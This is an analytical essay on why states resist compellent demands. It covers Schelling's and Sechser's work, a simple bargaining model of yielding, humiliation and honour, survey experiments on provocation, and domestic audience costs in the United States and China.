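# Why states resist demands to change course: visible submission and the fear of further demands

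## What a compellent demand is and how often it works

In a compellent demand, one state (the coercer) threatens to harm another (the target) unless the target changes what it is doing or gives up something it has. Examples are "withdraw your troops from the island" and "let the weapons inspectors in". A deterrent threat is meant to keep a state from doing something it has not yet done, such as crossing a border. Scholars of international relations class both as coercion.

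Compellent demands fail more often than the balance of strength between two states would suggest. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the political scientist Todd Sechser describes how the Soviet Union demanded a naval base, several islands and a new border from Finland, its small neighbour, in the autumn of 1939. Stalin believed his army could win a war easily. Finland refused, fought for more than three months, killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and then ceded more land than the Soviet Union had first demanded.

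Scholars disagree about why a weaker state would choose that. Some argue that open submission is humiliating, others that it hurts leaders politically at home, and others that it invites further demands. Sceptics think these consequences matter less than what is at stake and how much harm the coercer would do by carrying out its threat. The answer affects how a coercer should frame a demand, including any demand on the United States or China over artificial intelligence.

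### Who moves first, by when, and how far

The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), because English had no counterpart to "deterrence" for the more active kind of threat. He first contrasts the two by who has to act. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat. He can sit still, and the oncoming driver must decide whether to collide. If the oncoming driver wants to make the parked car move, he has to go so fast that he can no longer stop and only the parked driver can prevent the crash. This compellent threat is harder to arrange and more dangerous for the driver who makes it.

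A state making a compellent demand often has to start doing harm and keep it up until the target complies, while a state trying to deter only has to threaten harm if the other side acts. The compelling state must therefore choose a form of harm that it can bear for as long as the pressure takes to work. A state can use a tripwire to threaten a disaster far out of proportion to what the tripwire protects, because nothing goes off if the threat works. Threatening to throw a bomb unless somebody moves is much less convincing, because nobody quite believes the threat until the bomb is in the air, when it is too late to prevent the damage.

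Compellent demands also differ from deterrent threats in needing a deadline. Without one, the target can always comply later; as Schelling put it, "otherwise tomorrow never comes". A deterrent threat such as "If you cross this line we shoot" needs no date because the other side's crossing triggers it. The deadline for a compellent demand also has to suit what is demanded. A state cannot usefully threaten to bomb next Thursday if foreign troops have until next month to leave.

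Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, found that coercers rarely state a deadline, although Schelling thought one essential. Perhaps this is because leaders like to keep their freedom of action in a crisis. Sometimes the target can infer a deadline from events. When President Kennedy sent the navy to stop ships bound for Cuba in October 1962, the Soviet government had, by Schelling's estimate, about two days to decide whether its freighters should sail on.

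A demand to "go back" is less clear than a demand to "stop where you are" because it doesn't specify how far. Western troops in West Berlin were defending a place with a known boundary, so it was clear what they would resist. By contrast, Schelling imagined a Western force sent to relieve Budapest during the Soviet intervention of 1956. If the Soviet army had started to give way, the force's goal might have expanded from Budapest to all of Hungary, and then beyond. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy*, which combines a dataset with case studies, provides some statistical support for this worry. It found that non-specific demands made American coercion less likely to succeed. One possible reason is that a target may defy an unclear demand without intending to.

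A state facing a compellent demand has to judge how far the demands will go, which depends partly on whether it trusts the coercer. Any threat needs a matching promise, which Schelling called an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives the other side a choice only if it also means "and if you stop, I won't". With a deterrent threat, every day that the line holds and nobody shoots confirms the promise. A compellent demand needs the promise "move back a mile and I will not then try for a second mile", which the coercer cannot easily prove beforehand. Schelling's example was the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Once they were gone, the United States might have decided that it wanted the anti-aircraft batteries out too before it called off its ships.

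A demand to stop something already under way falls between deterrence and compellence. "Stop overflying our territory" resembles deterrence because it calls for inaction. But the target is already flying, so it must change its behaviour, and the coercer may have to begin the pressure and decide when to expect results. Schelling therefore treated such demands as partly compellent. How hard they are to specify depends on the activity. A demand to end spy flights clearly covers all of them, and both sides can see whether they have stopped. It is unclear what ending all support for insurgents would mean, because outsiders can hardly observe the support or say who is behind it. Schelling also thought that complying with a compellent demand looks more like submission than holding back under a deterrent threat does.

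Whether a threat counts as deterrent or compellent also depends on what each side regards as the status quo. In a dispute over how to classify past crises, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected to calling American threats against China in the 1950s deterrent. Washington saw itself as defending Taiwan, while Beijing saw an attempt to make it accept the division of its country. A coercer can believe it is only defending the status quo while the target, which decides whether to comply, sees a demand to give something up.

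### How often compellent demands succeed

Sechser built his dataset because the standard collections of international crises do not separate compellent from deterrent threats. It includes only episodes in which one state explicitly demands that another change the material status quo and threatens military force. The threat may be made in words or through troop movements that coincide with the demand. He leaves out threats between states already at war with each other, threats against rebels or terrorist groups, and demands that the target had to infer.

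Sechser uses the word "material" to address the kind of dispute Lebow and Stein raised. In 1950 the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call the warning compellent because Washington had already approved the crossing, but Sechser excludes it because American troops had not yet crossed. He also excludes cases in which a state seizes an island and then tells the previous owner to renounce its claim, since the owner can comply by doing nothing. The rule is somewhat artificial and drops cases that felt compellent to the people involved, but other researchers can apply it and get the same list.

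The result is 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001. The target complied in full in 87 of them (41.4%), which for Sechser means that it accepted the main substance of the demand without the coercer having to impose it. Partial compliance does not count towards the 41.4%, so coercers got something from their threats more often than that. Sechser also counts a threat as failed if the coercer had to use force to get what it demanded. For example, Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and an American-led coalition drove it out, so Sechser records a failed threat and notes separately what force achieved.

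The rate is hard to read as a measure of how stubborn targets are, partly because the data include threats that may have been insincere. Sechser sensibly keeps these threats because insincerity is often obvious only afterwards. But some coercers want a refusal, as Austria-Hungary did when it sent Serbia its ultimatum in July 1914 (too early for the dataset), and such refusals are weak evidence of the target's stubbornness.

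It can also be unclear whose threat worked. Sechser lists the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956 as a success. Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, a primer for military officers, uses the same crisis as an example of American compellence, in which President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their operations in Egypt. Both accounts may be partly right, but Sechser counts only military threats, so his count leaves out the American pressure.

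Other studies have found similar success rates. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and put the success rate of compellence at about 35%. In *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, Tim Sweijs, research director at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), examined 87 ultimata issued between 1920 and 2020, each with a specific demand, a deadline and a threat of violence. He found compliance in almost half. That rate is only slightly higher than Sechser's, and the deadlines may not explain the difference, because coercers who set them may differ from the rest in other ways.

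Most scholars believe compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser compares his 41.4% success rate for compellent threats with the 59% and 50% found in two studies of deterrent threats made on behalf of other countries. He rightly calls the comparison tentative. States issue the two kinds of threat in different circumstances, and successful deterrence is easy to overcount because a state that never meant to attack looks the same as one that was deterred.

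The breakdown of Sechser's episodes contains a larger surprise.

| Episodes | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 87 (41.4%) |
| Coercer outspent the target militarily | 163 | 59 (36.2%) |
| Coercer did not outspend the target | 47 | 28 (59.6%) |
| Coercer had a nuclear advantage | 33 | 6 (18.2%) |
| Coercer had no nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 (45.8%) |
| Coercer mobilised or displayed forces | 162 | 81 (50.0%) |
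| Coercer did not | 48 | 6 (12.5%) |

Coercers that outspent their targets did much worse than the others, and the difference is probably not due to chance. Nuclear powers facing states without nuclear weapons did even worse. These results seem to suggest that strength is a handicap, but the last two rows show that coercers that displayed force succeeded four times as often as those that did not.

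The spending figures do not show that a coercer gains by being weak, because states choose whom to threaten. A state that threatens a stronger one presumably has some particular reason to think the threat will work. Perhaps it cares a great deal about the issue and the target does not. Turkey may have been in that position in 1922 and 1923, when it was trying to get British, French and Italian forces out of territory it claimed. The 47 episodes in which the coercer did not outspend the target leave out the many weaker states that decided not to make a threat, while strong states can risk threats that are less likely to work.

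States also choose how much to demand, and Sechser models this choice formally. A target owns something worth 1, and a coercer demands a share x of it. If the target refuses, there is a war, which the coercer wins with probability p, taking everything. War costs the target c whether it wins or loses. The target keeps 1 − x if it yields and expects 1 − p − c if it fights, so it yields whenever x is at most p + c. A coercer that knew p and c would demand exactly p + c and always get it. A strong coercer would therefore demand more than a weak one but succeed no more often.

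A demand can fail when the coercer does not know the target's cost of war. Suppose that cost is t for a tough target and w, which is larger, for a weak one. The coercer can demand p + t, which either type would accept, or risk war by demanding p + w, which only the weak type would accept. If the coercer's own cost of war is d, the larger demand has the higher expected payoff when the chance of facing a tough target is below (w − t)/(d + w).

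Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of strength. With d = 0.2, t = 0.1 and w = 0.2, the coercer gambles if it thinks the chance that the target is tough is below 25%. If the coercer becomes stronger, so that war costs it half as much and costs either type of target twice as much, the threshold rises to 40%. The stronger coercer therefore gambles in situations where the weaker one would have played safe, and it meets more refusals. It still does better on average, because it gains more from the demands that succeed.

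The spending figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Sechser's dataset records the type of demand each coercer made (territory, a policy change, reparations, a new leader) but not its size, so the 210 episodes cannot show whether strong states demanded too much. He has also suggested a different mechanism, in which a coercer's power raises the reputational stakes for the target.

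The overall rate of 41.4% is also a limited guide to the largest states today, because it mostly describes demands on small and middling states, under threat of military force, in the last century. Sechser counts 242 pairs of coercer and target, and the target was a major power in only 36 of them. In 20 of those, the coercer was a major power too. Several of the 36 come from the same crisis, as when the Soviet Union threatened Britain and France together over Suez, so there are fewer than 36 independent tests. China is the most frequent target, with 24 appearances, but that is because of Japan's demands in the 1930s, when China was not a great power. The United States is not among the ten most frequent targets.

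### A simple condition for yielding

In Sechser's bargaining model, the target yields if what it would hand over (x) is worth no more to it than what it expects to lose by refusing (L). The same rule applies to threats of any kind. In the model, L is p + c, the chance of losing everything in a war plus the cost of fighting it. For a threat of sanctions or a cut in supplies, L would be the expected economic damage. In either case, the target discounts this loss for the possibility that the coercer is bluffing.

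L should include only losses that compliance would prevent. Biddle points out that a state has no reason to give in if it expects to suffer either way, however terrible the suffering. A coercer therefore gains no leverage from a punishment it cannot stop.

The rule so far leaves out everything the target might lose through the act of yielding itself. Schelling put that in almost as an aside. In a parenthesis about the ideal compellent action he required two things: the demand must be less unattractive than the threatened consequences, and the manner of complying must not bring costs in "prestige, reputation, or self-respect" that outweigh the threat. Read literally, he weighs each against the threat on its own. It makes more sense to add them, since a target that yields bears both. Write k for the cost of yielding, meaning whatever the target loses by complying beyond the thing demanded.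 The target yields if

x + k ≤ L.

Suppose a target would lose 6 by meeting a demand (x) and expects to lose 10 from the threat if it refuses (L). If yielding brings no further loss (k = 0), the target complies, because 6 is less than 10. If yielding also brings a loss of 5 in other ways (k = 5), the target would lose 11 by complying, so it refuses. The demand and the threat are the same in both cases, so an observer who looked only at x and L would call the refusal irrational.

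A coercer facing that refusal has three options. It can raise L from 10 to 11 or more by making the threat heavier or more believable. It can cut x from 6 to 5 by asking for less. Or it can keep both the same and lower k from 5 to 4 by changing how it makes the demand or what compliance would look like. Any of these changes is just enough to make the target comply, but one can offset another. Suppose a louder, more public threat raises L to 14 but also raises k to 9. The total loss from complying, x + k, is then 15, which is still more than L, so the target still refuses.

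The units are arbitrary and nobody can measure k directly, so it is easy to misuse. Whenever a state refuses a demand that it seems to have had an interest in accepting, one can say that k must have been large. Finland lost more by refusing Stalin's demands in 1939 than it would have lost on paper by yielding, which could mean that k was large. It could equally mean that Finnish leaders underestimated L, or that the islands and the border were worth more to them than an outsider would suppose. The refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is right. To show that k matters, one needs evidence in which k changes while the demand and the threat stay roughly the same, or a record of what the leaders feared.

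The term k is the sum of three losses, k = h + a + f. Humiliation, h, is the loss of standing or self-respect when a state visibly submits. Punishment at home, a, falls on the leader who gave way. Finally, f is what the target expects to lose to further demands if its compliance encourages the coercer, or anyone else watching, to make them. The explanations for resistance differ on which of these is large. The sceptics think all three are usually small next to x and L, so a state that refuses has mostly just decided that it wants to keep the thing, or that the threat is not worth fearing.

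## The view that yielding humiliates because it is seen

Schelling begins his explanation of why states resist with the difference between acting and not acting. A state that heeds a deterrent threat only has to refrain from acting. *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland that the rival government on Taiwan held with American support. China did not take it. American threats may have been the reason, but Beijing never had to admit that, and it kept saying it would take the island when it chose. Soviet leaders could likewise say that they had never meant to attack Western Europe, and nobody could prove otherwise. If a threat is in place before the other side has thought of the forbidden act, that side may never make a decision it has to explain.

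A state that gives in to a compellent demand has to act after the threat has been made. If it withdraws its troops a week after an ultimatum, it can give another reason, but few people will believe that it was going to withdraw them anyway. The Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had already been about to remove its missiles from Cuba. Observers therefore see the act as submission to the threat, and Schelling thought that this made it harder for a state to give in.

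Schelling illustrated the point with Guantanamo, the American naval base on the Cuban coast, where Fidel Castro's government cut off the water in 1964. If the Americans had left then, everyone would have seen them submit. Schelling asked his readers to suppose instead that an earthquake or a change in the weather had dried up the supply, and that bringing water by tanker cost too much. The Americans might then have left without seeming to give in to Castro or seeming afraid to take reprisals. They would have lost the same base in both cases, so in the model x is the same and only k differs, because observers would draw different conclusions about why the Americans left.

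Quemoy was also an example of American resistance to pressure. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, used to say that the United States had no vital interest in the island but could not let itself be forced to evacuate it. When China pressed harder, American determination grew. Schelling suspected that almost everyone in America, including the president, would have been relieved in the late 1950s if an earthquake had slowly sunk Quemoy into the sea. If he was right, the island was worth nothing or less to the United States, and the refusal to leave must have come from k.

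The United States may have had other reasons to defend Quemoy. Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, had moved a large part of his best troops there, which made evacuation under fire very difficult and left the Americans little choice but to help him if China attacked. Dulles may also have worried more about what China would demand next than about humiliation. Quemoy is fairly good evidence that k can matter more than the thing demanded, but it doesn't show which part of k was large.

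### How a threat can defeat itself

Schelling also argued that pressure changes what compliance means. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in early 1965, it wanted the North to reduce its support for the Vietcong, the insurgents in South Vietnam. Before the bombing, the North could have cut that support for its own reasons, but afterwards the same step would have looked like surrender. The bombing could make the North more willing to comply, but it also gave the North a new reason to refuse. If a threat adds more to the reasons for refusing than to the reasons for complying, it makes compliance less likely.

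In the previous section's example, x was 6, k was 5 and L was 10, so the target refused by a margin of only 1. Suppose the coercer starts bombing. L rises from 10 to 13, but k rises from 5 to 9 because compliance would be an obvious submission. The target would lose 15 by yielding and 13 by refusing. The margin has grown from 1 to 2, so the bombing has moved the target further from yielding. More pressure brings the target closer to yielding only if it adds more to L than to k.

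Schelling did not say how k grows as the pressure continues, and the advice to a coercer depends on it. If k jumps to 9 when the first bombs fall and then stays there, the coercer can still succeed by continuing until L reaches 15, and its worst choice is to start and soon stop. But if every new blow adds as much to k as to L, which is roughly what Dulles described at Quemoy, no amount of pressure will be enough. North Vietnam's long resistance doesn't show how k grows, because its leaders may simply have valued victory in the South more than anything the bombing could destroy. In that case x was large and humiliation had little effect on their decision to hold out.

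Some coercers want the humiliation. Kennedy probably wanted the Soviet Union to comply visibly over Cuba, so that its leaders would see the risk in similar ventures. In Vietnam the Americans mainly wanted the North to reduce its support for the Vietcong, and embarrassing the North only made that harder to achieve.

### Honour and status as motives

Schelling took it for granted that states care about prestige and self-respect, and later scholars have tried to explain why. In *Honor, Symbols, and War*, the political scientist Barry O'Neill used game theory to analyse honour, face, prestige, insults and apologies between states. He argued that a challenge to a state's honour matters only if the state sees it as one. An outsider who thinks a demand is trivial may therefore misjudge how the target will take it.

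Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang's *Coercion and Provocation* (2019) describes honour as a right to respect that its holder should be willing to defend by force, especially after an insult or an attempt at coercion. On this account, a coercer calls the target's honour into question as soon as it demands a change of course. The target loses honour if it gives way but can defend it by resisting, even if resisting does it great harm.

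Dafoe and his co-authors distinguish honour from reputation. A state values its reputation for resolve because it discourages later challenges, so damage to that reputation belongs under f in the model. People value honour for its own sake, so its loss belongs under h. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a leader who wants others to expect resistance has reason to cultivate a quick temper. President Andrew Jackson was famous for his rages, but a friend remarked that he knew when to get into one and when not to.

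Status, a state's rank in the eyes of others, is a related motive. Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, writes that leaders have often been obsessed with how other leaders perceive them, and that historians trace many wars to honour, status and prestige. Friedrichs (2015) distinguishes cultures in which people base their self-worth on honour, on face or on dignity, and argues that humiliation affects politics differently in each. If so, a coercer cannot estimate h by imagining itself in the target's place.

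Two older episodes show how an insult can outweigh the matter in dispute. In the XYZ Affair of 1797 and 1798, French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats. The American public was furious, and its slogan was "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute". Taken literally, the slogan means that Americans would rather pay a great deal to resist than a little to comply, which makes sense only if k is large. In 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck edited the report of a conversation between his king and the French ambassador to make the exchange look insulting. France declared war, although the material stakes had not changed.

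These cases are weak evidence on their own. Scholars remember them because they ended in uproar or war, and nobody has counted the insults that states ignored. The honour account also treats a state as a person who can feel shame, though Schelling warned against carrying that analogy too far. A government's decision depends on who holds authority. Schelling noted that Japan's surrender in 1945 owed as much to changes in who had influence in Tokyo as to anyone's change of mind. A new leader who did not make the original policy may find it much less humiliating to abandon.

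### The provocation experiments

Political scientists call it provocation when a threat or an attack makes the target more determined to resist. Provocation is hard to establish from history. The American public became far more willing to fight Japan after Pearl Harbor, but this may have had several causes besides injured honour. The attack and the war both grew out of an older quarrel. Americans also learned something about Japanese intentions from the attack, and it killed people whose deaths would have been pointless if the United States had retreated.

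Dafoe and colleagues designed a survey experiment to separate these explanations. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had registered the design and analysis in advance. Earlier pilot studies, including one in China, had given similar results. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to five groups. Every group read about a tense dispute over whether American forces may operate in the East China Sea, where China claims an air defence zone, and four of the groups each also read about an incident. Respondents then said how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

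| What respondents read | Number | Would use force if necessary | Would do so even at the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dispute only | 357 | 40% | 5% |
| American pilot dies in a storm on a routine flight | 322 | 43% | 6% |
| Chinese plane makes dangerous passes and nearly hits an American plane | 352 | 46% | 5% |
| Same passes, but the planes collide and the American pilot dies | 380 | 58% | 6% |
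| Chinese plane shoots down an American plane and the pilot dies | 350 | 63% | 9% |

The shootdown raised support for using force from 40% to 63%. (The paper's main text gives 64%, but the counts in its appendix come to 63%.) It also raised the share of people who would accept at least a low risk of war from 42% to 58%, some economic cost from 57% to 66%, and further military deaths from 27% to 38%. None of these increases is likely to be due to chance. The researchers also told half the respondents that American forces in the area were superior to China's and the other half that they were inferior. The shootdown's effects were roughly six to ten times larger than the effect of being told one rather than the other.

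The last column of the table shows that most of the people who came to support force because of the shootdown still did not want to risk a war, which makes the result less alarming than it first looks.

The design controls for the older quarrel by giving every group the same one. It also directly measures willingness to use force, which historians usually have to infer from what a state did. That inference can be wrong, since a state may fight because its situation has changed, without being any more determined than before.

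To test whether people became more resolute because they had learned something about China, one can compare the two groups that read about dangerous flying. People who read about the shootdown did seem to learn something, since they thought China was more likely to be planning a larger military presence. In the collision and near-collision stories, however, the Chinese pilot flies the same way and only luck decides whether the planes touch. The researchers designed the pair to resemble a natural experiment, in which chance determines who is exposed to an event. The two groups held much the same beliefs about China's plans and military strength, yet support for force was 58% after the collision and 46% after the near miss. Willingness to bear economic costs was 66% after the collision and 58% after the near miss. Tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war was also higher after the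 collision, but those differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that some readers may still have inferred that a pilot who hits another plane was flying more recklessly.

The storm story is a placebo that tests whether people simply want to justify losses already suffered. The pilot dies on duty in the disputed area, but China is not involved. If losses alone hardened people, this death should have done so too, but none of the four measures rose by more than chance would explain. Groups of this size could miss a small effect, but the contrast with the collision, which also killed one pilot, is large (43% against 58%).

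The evidence about motives is weaker. The researchers asked people to rate the importance of several considerations from 0 (not important) to 3 (very important). The shootdown raised the importance of punishing China by 0.41 points, and the collision raised it by 0.23. Honouring the dead pilot mattered about half a point more after either incident than after the storm. Access to the East China Sea hardly became more important, which suggests that the value of the disputed access stayed about the same while something else grew. The importance of maintaining America's reputation rose by 0.01 points after the shootdown and 0.14 after the collision, and the second increase was borderline statistically significant. Neither incident changed what people thought other countries would conclude if the United States dropped its claim. The researchers regard revenge and honour as better explanations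 than concern for a deterrent reputation, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

These results support Schelling only indirectly. China did not issue an ultimatum in any of the stories, and the researchers did not vary whether anyone would see the United States back down. Wanting revenge for a dead pilot is also different from fearing to look submissive. The near miss, the study's closest example of pressure without bloodshed, raised support for force by only about 5 points over the control group, which could well be chance. Hardly anyone wanted to give way to begin with; only 11% of the control group thought the United States should not assert its claims, compared with 8% of those who read about the shootdown. A direct test of Schelling's view would keep the demand and the threat the same and change only how visible compliance would be.

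### Whether leaders react as survey respondents do

The main objection to these experiments is that survey respondents are not leaders. The respondents earned a dollar for about five minutes' work and would not have to answer for a war. A president has advisers, intelligence reports and usually some time to calm down. Kennedy faced a real version of the shootdown scenario in October 1962, when Soviet forces brought down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. His military commanders pressed him to strike back, and he refused. In 2001 a Chinese pilot died in a collision with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island, and an American apology helped reduce the tension. Two cases don't prove much, but they show that a provocation need not lead to escalation when leaders want to avoid it.

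One reply is that leaders have to answer to people like the respondents. That may well be true, but then the experiments are evidence about punishment at home (a), and they don't show whether leaders themselves feel humiliated.

A better reply uses evidence about leaders. About a third of American presidents grew up in the South, which researchers have long studied as a culture of honour, one that expects a man to answer insults and challenges. In *Honor and War*, Dafoe and Caughey (2016) compared how Southern and other presidents handled conflicts with other countries. Conflicts under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve force and lasted twice as long on average. They were also three times as likely to end in an American victory, as one might expect if these presidents were less willing to back down. Other characteristics of Southern presidencies did not seem to explain the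 differences.

This is stronger evidence than leaders' own statements, since a leader who talks about national honour may be looking for a respectable reason to do what he wanted anyway. But the number of presidents is small, so a few unusual ones could affect the result. The comparison also includes conflicts in which nobody made a demand on the United States. It concerns how much presidents care about their reputation for resolve, which combines h with f. A president who would be ashamed to give way and one who expects a further demand if he does could behave in the same way.

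## The view that leaders fear punishment at home

A leader who feels no shame about submitting and expects no further demands may still refuse because voters or colleagues would punish him for complying. This punishment, written *a*, is the second part of the cost of yielding. Political scientists call the punishment a leader faces at home for backing down an audience cost. Most of their research concerns the coercer's leader, who makes a threat and then fails to carry it out. The target's leader backs down by doing what another state demanded, so evidence about bluffing does not always apply to yielding.

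### The coercer's leader

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition. Two leaders decide at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. Whoever backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

Fearon distinguished audience costs from the loss of whatever is in dispute, which he took to be the same whether a leader concedes on the first day of a crisis or after a month of escalation. Audience costs add to that loss because the leader has made public threats or moved troops. Fearon thought publics tend to punish a leader more for deploying troops and then conceding than for conceding at once.

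Audience costs can help a coercer in two ways. A leader who does not mean to fight will hesitate to make a public threat if he would be punished at home for abandoning it, so the threat is evidence of resolve. Once he has made the threat, backing down may be worse for him than war, even if he would not have fought before. Fearon concluded that democracies, where voters can remove a leader, should win more of their crises. One of his examples was Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba, after which Kennedy would have found it hard to let the missiles stay.

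In the model of yielding, the coercer's audience cost changes L but not k. Suppose the threatened punishment would do the target 20 units of harm, and the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the coercer will carry it out. Then L is 10. If the coercer's leader repeats the threat on television and the target's estimate rises to 65%, L rises to 13.

### The target's leader

Some scholars define audience costs more broadly. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes them as the penalty leaders suffer for backing down before their opponents, which covers leaders who yield as well as those who bluff. Fearon's distinction then also applies to the target. Part of the target leader's audience cost, a, is the penalty for giving way at all, and another part builds up if the leader has publicly vowed not to.

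Suppose that x is 6, L is 10 and the target would lose 2 through humiliation and further demands. If the leader would lose another 1 at home by giving way at once, the total is 9 and he complies. If he first tells the nation that he will never give in, and would lose another 3 by breaking that vow, the total is 12 and he refuses, even though the coercer has changed nothing.

A leader might make such a vow because it can persuade the coercer to give up. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz worked through this logic, which Snyder and Borghard (2011) summarise in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. The more a target's leader would be punished at home for yielding, the more likely he is to stand firm and the less likely the coercer is to persist. But both leaders may commit themselves before either knows how resolved the other is. In Fearon's model, this can lead to a war neither would have chosen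 at the start.

The coercer's own language can also make yielding more politically damaging for the other leader. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager found that people judge a settlement partly by whether it seems fair, so a leader is sometimes most popular when he splits the disputed good equally. But when the foreign leader used bellicose rhetoric, the public was more inclined to see a compromise as imposed, and its own leader's political incentives shifted towards war. This suggests one reason to threaten in private, an option Shuhei Kurizaki has modelled.

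The coercer's leader has a domestic political reason to display the concession that the other leader needs to play down. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) reports a large randomised experiment in which the president's approval was higher when the foreign state conceded than after any other outcome of the crisis.

### Measuring the cost of an empty threat

Audience costs are hard to measure from history because of a selection problem. If leaders avoid bluffing when they would be punished severely for it, the historical record will contain few cases of punishment, even though the fear of it shaped what leaders did.

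Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments in the United States to test whether the public disapproves of leaders who back down from threats. All respondents read about a country that sends its army to take over a neighbour. Some then read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to push the invaders back but did not follow through. Because Tomz assigned the stories at random, the groups were otherwise alike, and any difference in approval came from the abandoned threat. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher among those who read that the president had backed down. Politically active citizens also disapproved more when he backed down, and respondents who disapproved tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence.

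In Tomz's story, the president gives up on coercing another country, while the control group's president never gets involved. The 16 points therefore measure the punishment for bluffing. Nobody threatens the United States in the story, and the punishment for yielding to a foreign demand could be different. It could be larger, because the country also submits to someone, or smaller, because the leader may never have promised anything.

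### Whether autocrats have an audience

Fearon expected audience costs to be larger in democracies. Jessica Weeks disputed this in 2008, arguing that party bosses, generals or other members of an autocrat's elite can punish him too. In her account, an autocrat's threats are as credible as a democratic leader's if the audience can punish him, the audience disapproves of backing down, and foreigners can see both. She found that most kinds of autocracy were about as good as democracies at making credible threats.

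Weeks was writing about coercers, and her third condition matters less for a target, because an autocrat who expects his colleagues to remove him for giving in will be afraid to give in whether or not foreigners know of that risk. A coercer that doesn't know will underestimate k and may demand too much. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, two years after he withdrew the missiles from Cuba, though they had many other complaints.

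Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that nationalist protest can have a similar effect in China. Protesters may turn on the government if it gives way to the foreigners they are angry with, and protests become harder to stop as they grow. A government that allows them therefore makes it riskier for itself to back down. In five surveys, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, especially among internet users and elites. Beijing often tells other governments that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, as the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes. But Beijing also has extensive means of controlling public opinion, and it would have reason to make this claim even if it simply did not want to compromise.

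In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, Li and Chen (2018) ran the most direct test in China, repeating Tomz's experiment in a 2014 online survey of 3,261 Chinese adults. The table shows how many percentage points higher disapproval was than for a government that stayed out.

| What the government did before backing down | United States (Tomz) | China (Li and Chen) |
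|---|---|---|
| Threatened force | 16 | 12 |
| Displayed force | 16 | 7.5 |
| Used force without losing soldiers | 23 | 6.8 |
| Used force and lost soldiers | 32 | 13 |

Chinese respondents punished an empty threat almost as much as Americans did. But as the crisis escalated, the punishment roughly doubled among Americans, while among Chinese respondents it fell and then recovered. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public gives its government some credit for showing force, which would leave the government more room to retreat.

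Chinese readers may have found it odd that their government would try to expel an invader from a third country, so in 2015 Li and Chen ran another experiment, with 2,114 people, about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 8.7 points higher when China promised troops and then failed to send them or pulled them out early. Of the 256 disapproving respondents who gave a usable reason, 158 mentioned China's international reputation and credibility.

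Li and Chen also asked people who disapproved in their first survey what they would do about it. About half said they would forward critical posts online, 23% would write their own and 24% would do nothing. That is a mild punishment, although a government that worries about street protest may take it seriously. Communist Party members punished an empty threat less than other people did (6.3 points compared with 11), which fits poorly with the idea that insiders hold the leader to account. However, Weeks had in mind an elite far above ordinary party members. The respondents were also younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

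For a coercer's audience costs to raise L, the target has to notice them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this in October 2025 with 1,404 Americans. In their scenario, a foreign country demands that the United States remove a military base from a neighbouring state, and in some versions it threatens to remove the base by force. The United States keeps the base and the foreign country does nothing. Respondents expected the foreign leader's approval among his own people to be 28.6 points lower if he had made the threat. The drop was 27.1 points if the country was a democracy and 30.0 if it was a dictatorship, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The threat also made respondents 22 to 24 points more likely to expect an attack, with no clear difference between the two kinds of government.

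Takei and colleagues' results concern the credibility of the coercer. The United States is the target in their scenario, but they did not ask whether it should give in or what would happen to a president who did. Their results conflict somewhat with *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang 2015), which used a statistical model of real disputes to estimate both the audience costs that leaders incurred and those they avoided. It found audience costs in several types of regime but larger ones in democracies. Both results could be right if Americans do not perceive this difference.

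A threat can backfire even when the target believes it. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 experts in nine countries, including the United States, about an imagined crisis between their own country and China. They gave their views while the two governments were talking in private, and again after Beijing had issued a public threat, stirred up anger online and allowed street demonstrations. The experts became more convinced that China would use force or economic punishment and would not back down. But more of them moved towards approving a military response and standing firm than towards caution. In the model's terms, China's public commitment raised both L and resistance, and resistance seems to have risen more. Chubb had no separate group that heard only of continued private talks, so some of the change may come from asking people twice.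 The respondents were analysts, former officials and policy advisers, so the result is more relevant to governments than most surveys of the public.

### When outside pressure rallies the public

Hardship can unite people behind their leader, which scholars call a rally-round-the-flag effect, even when coercers hope it will turn them against him. Baliga and Sjöström (2023), in *Optimal Compellence*, explain this effect with a model in which citizens are perfectly rational but know less than their leader does.

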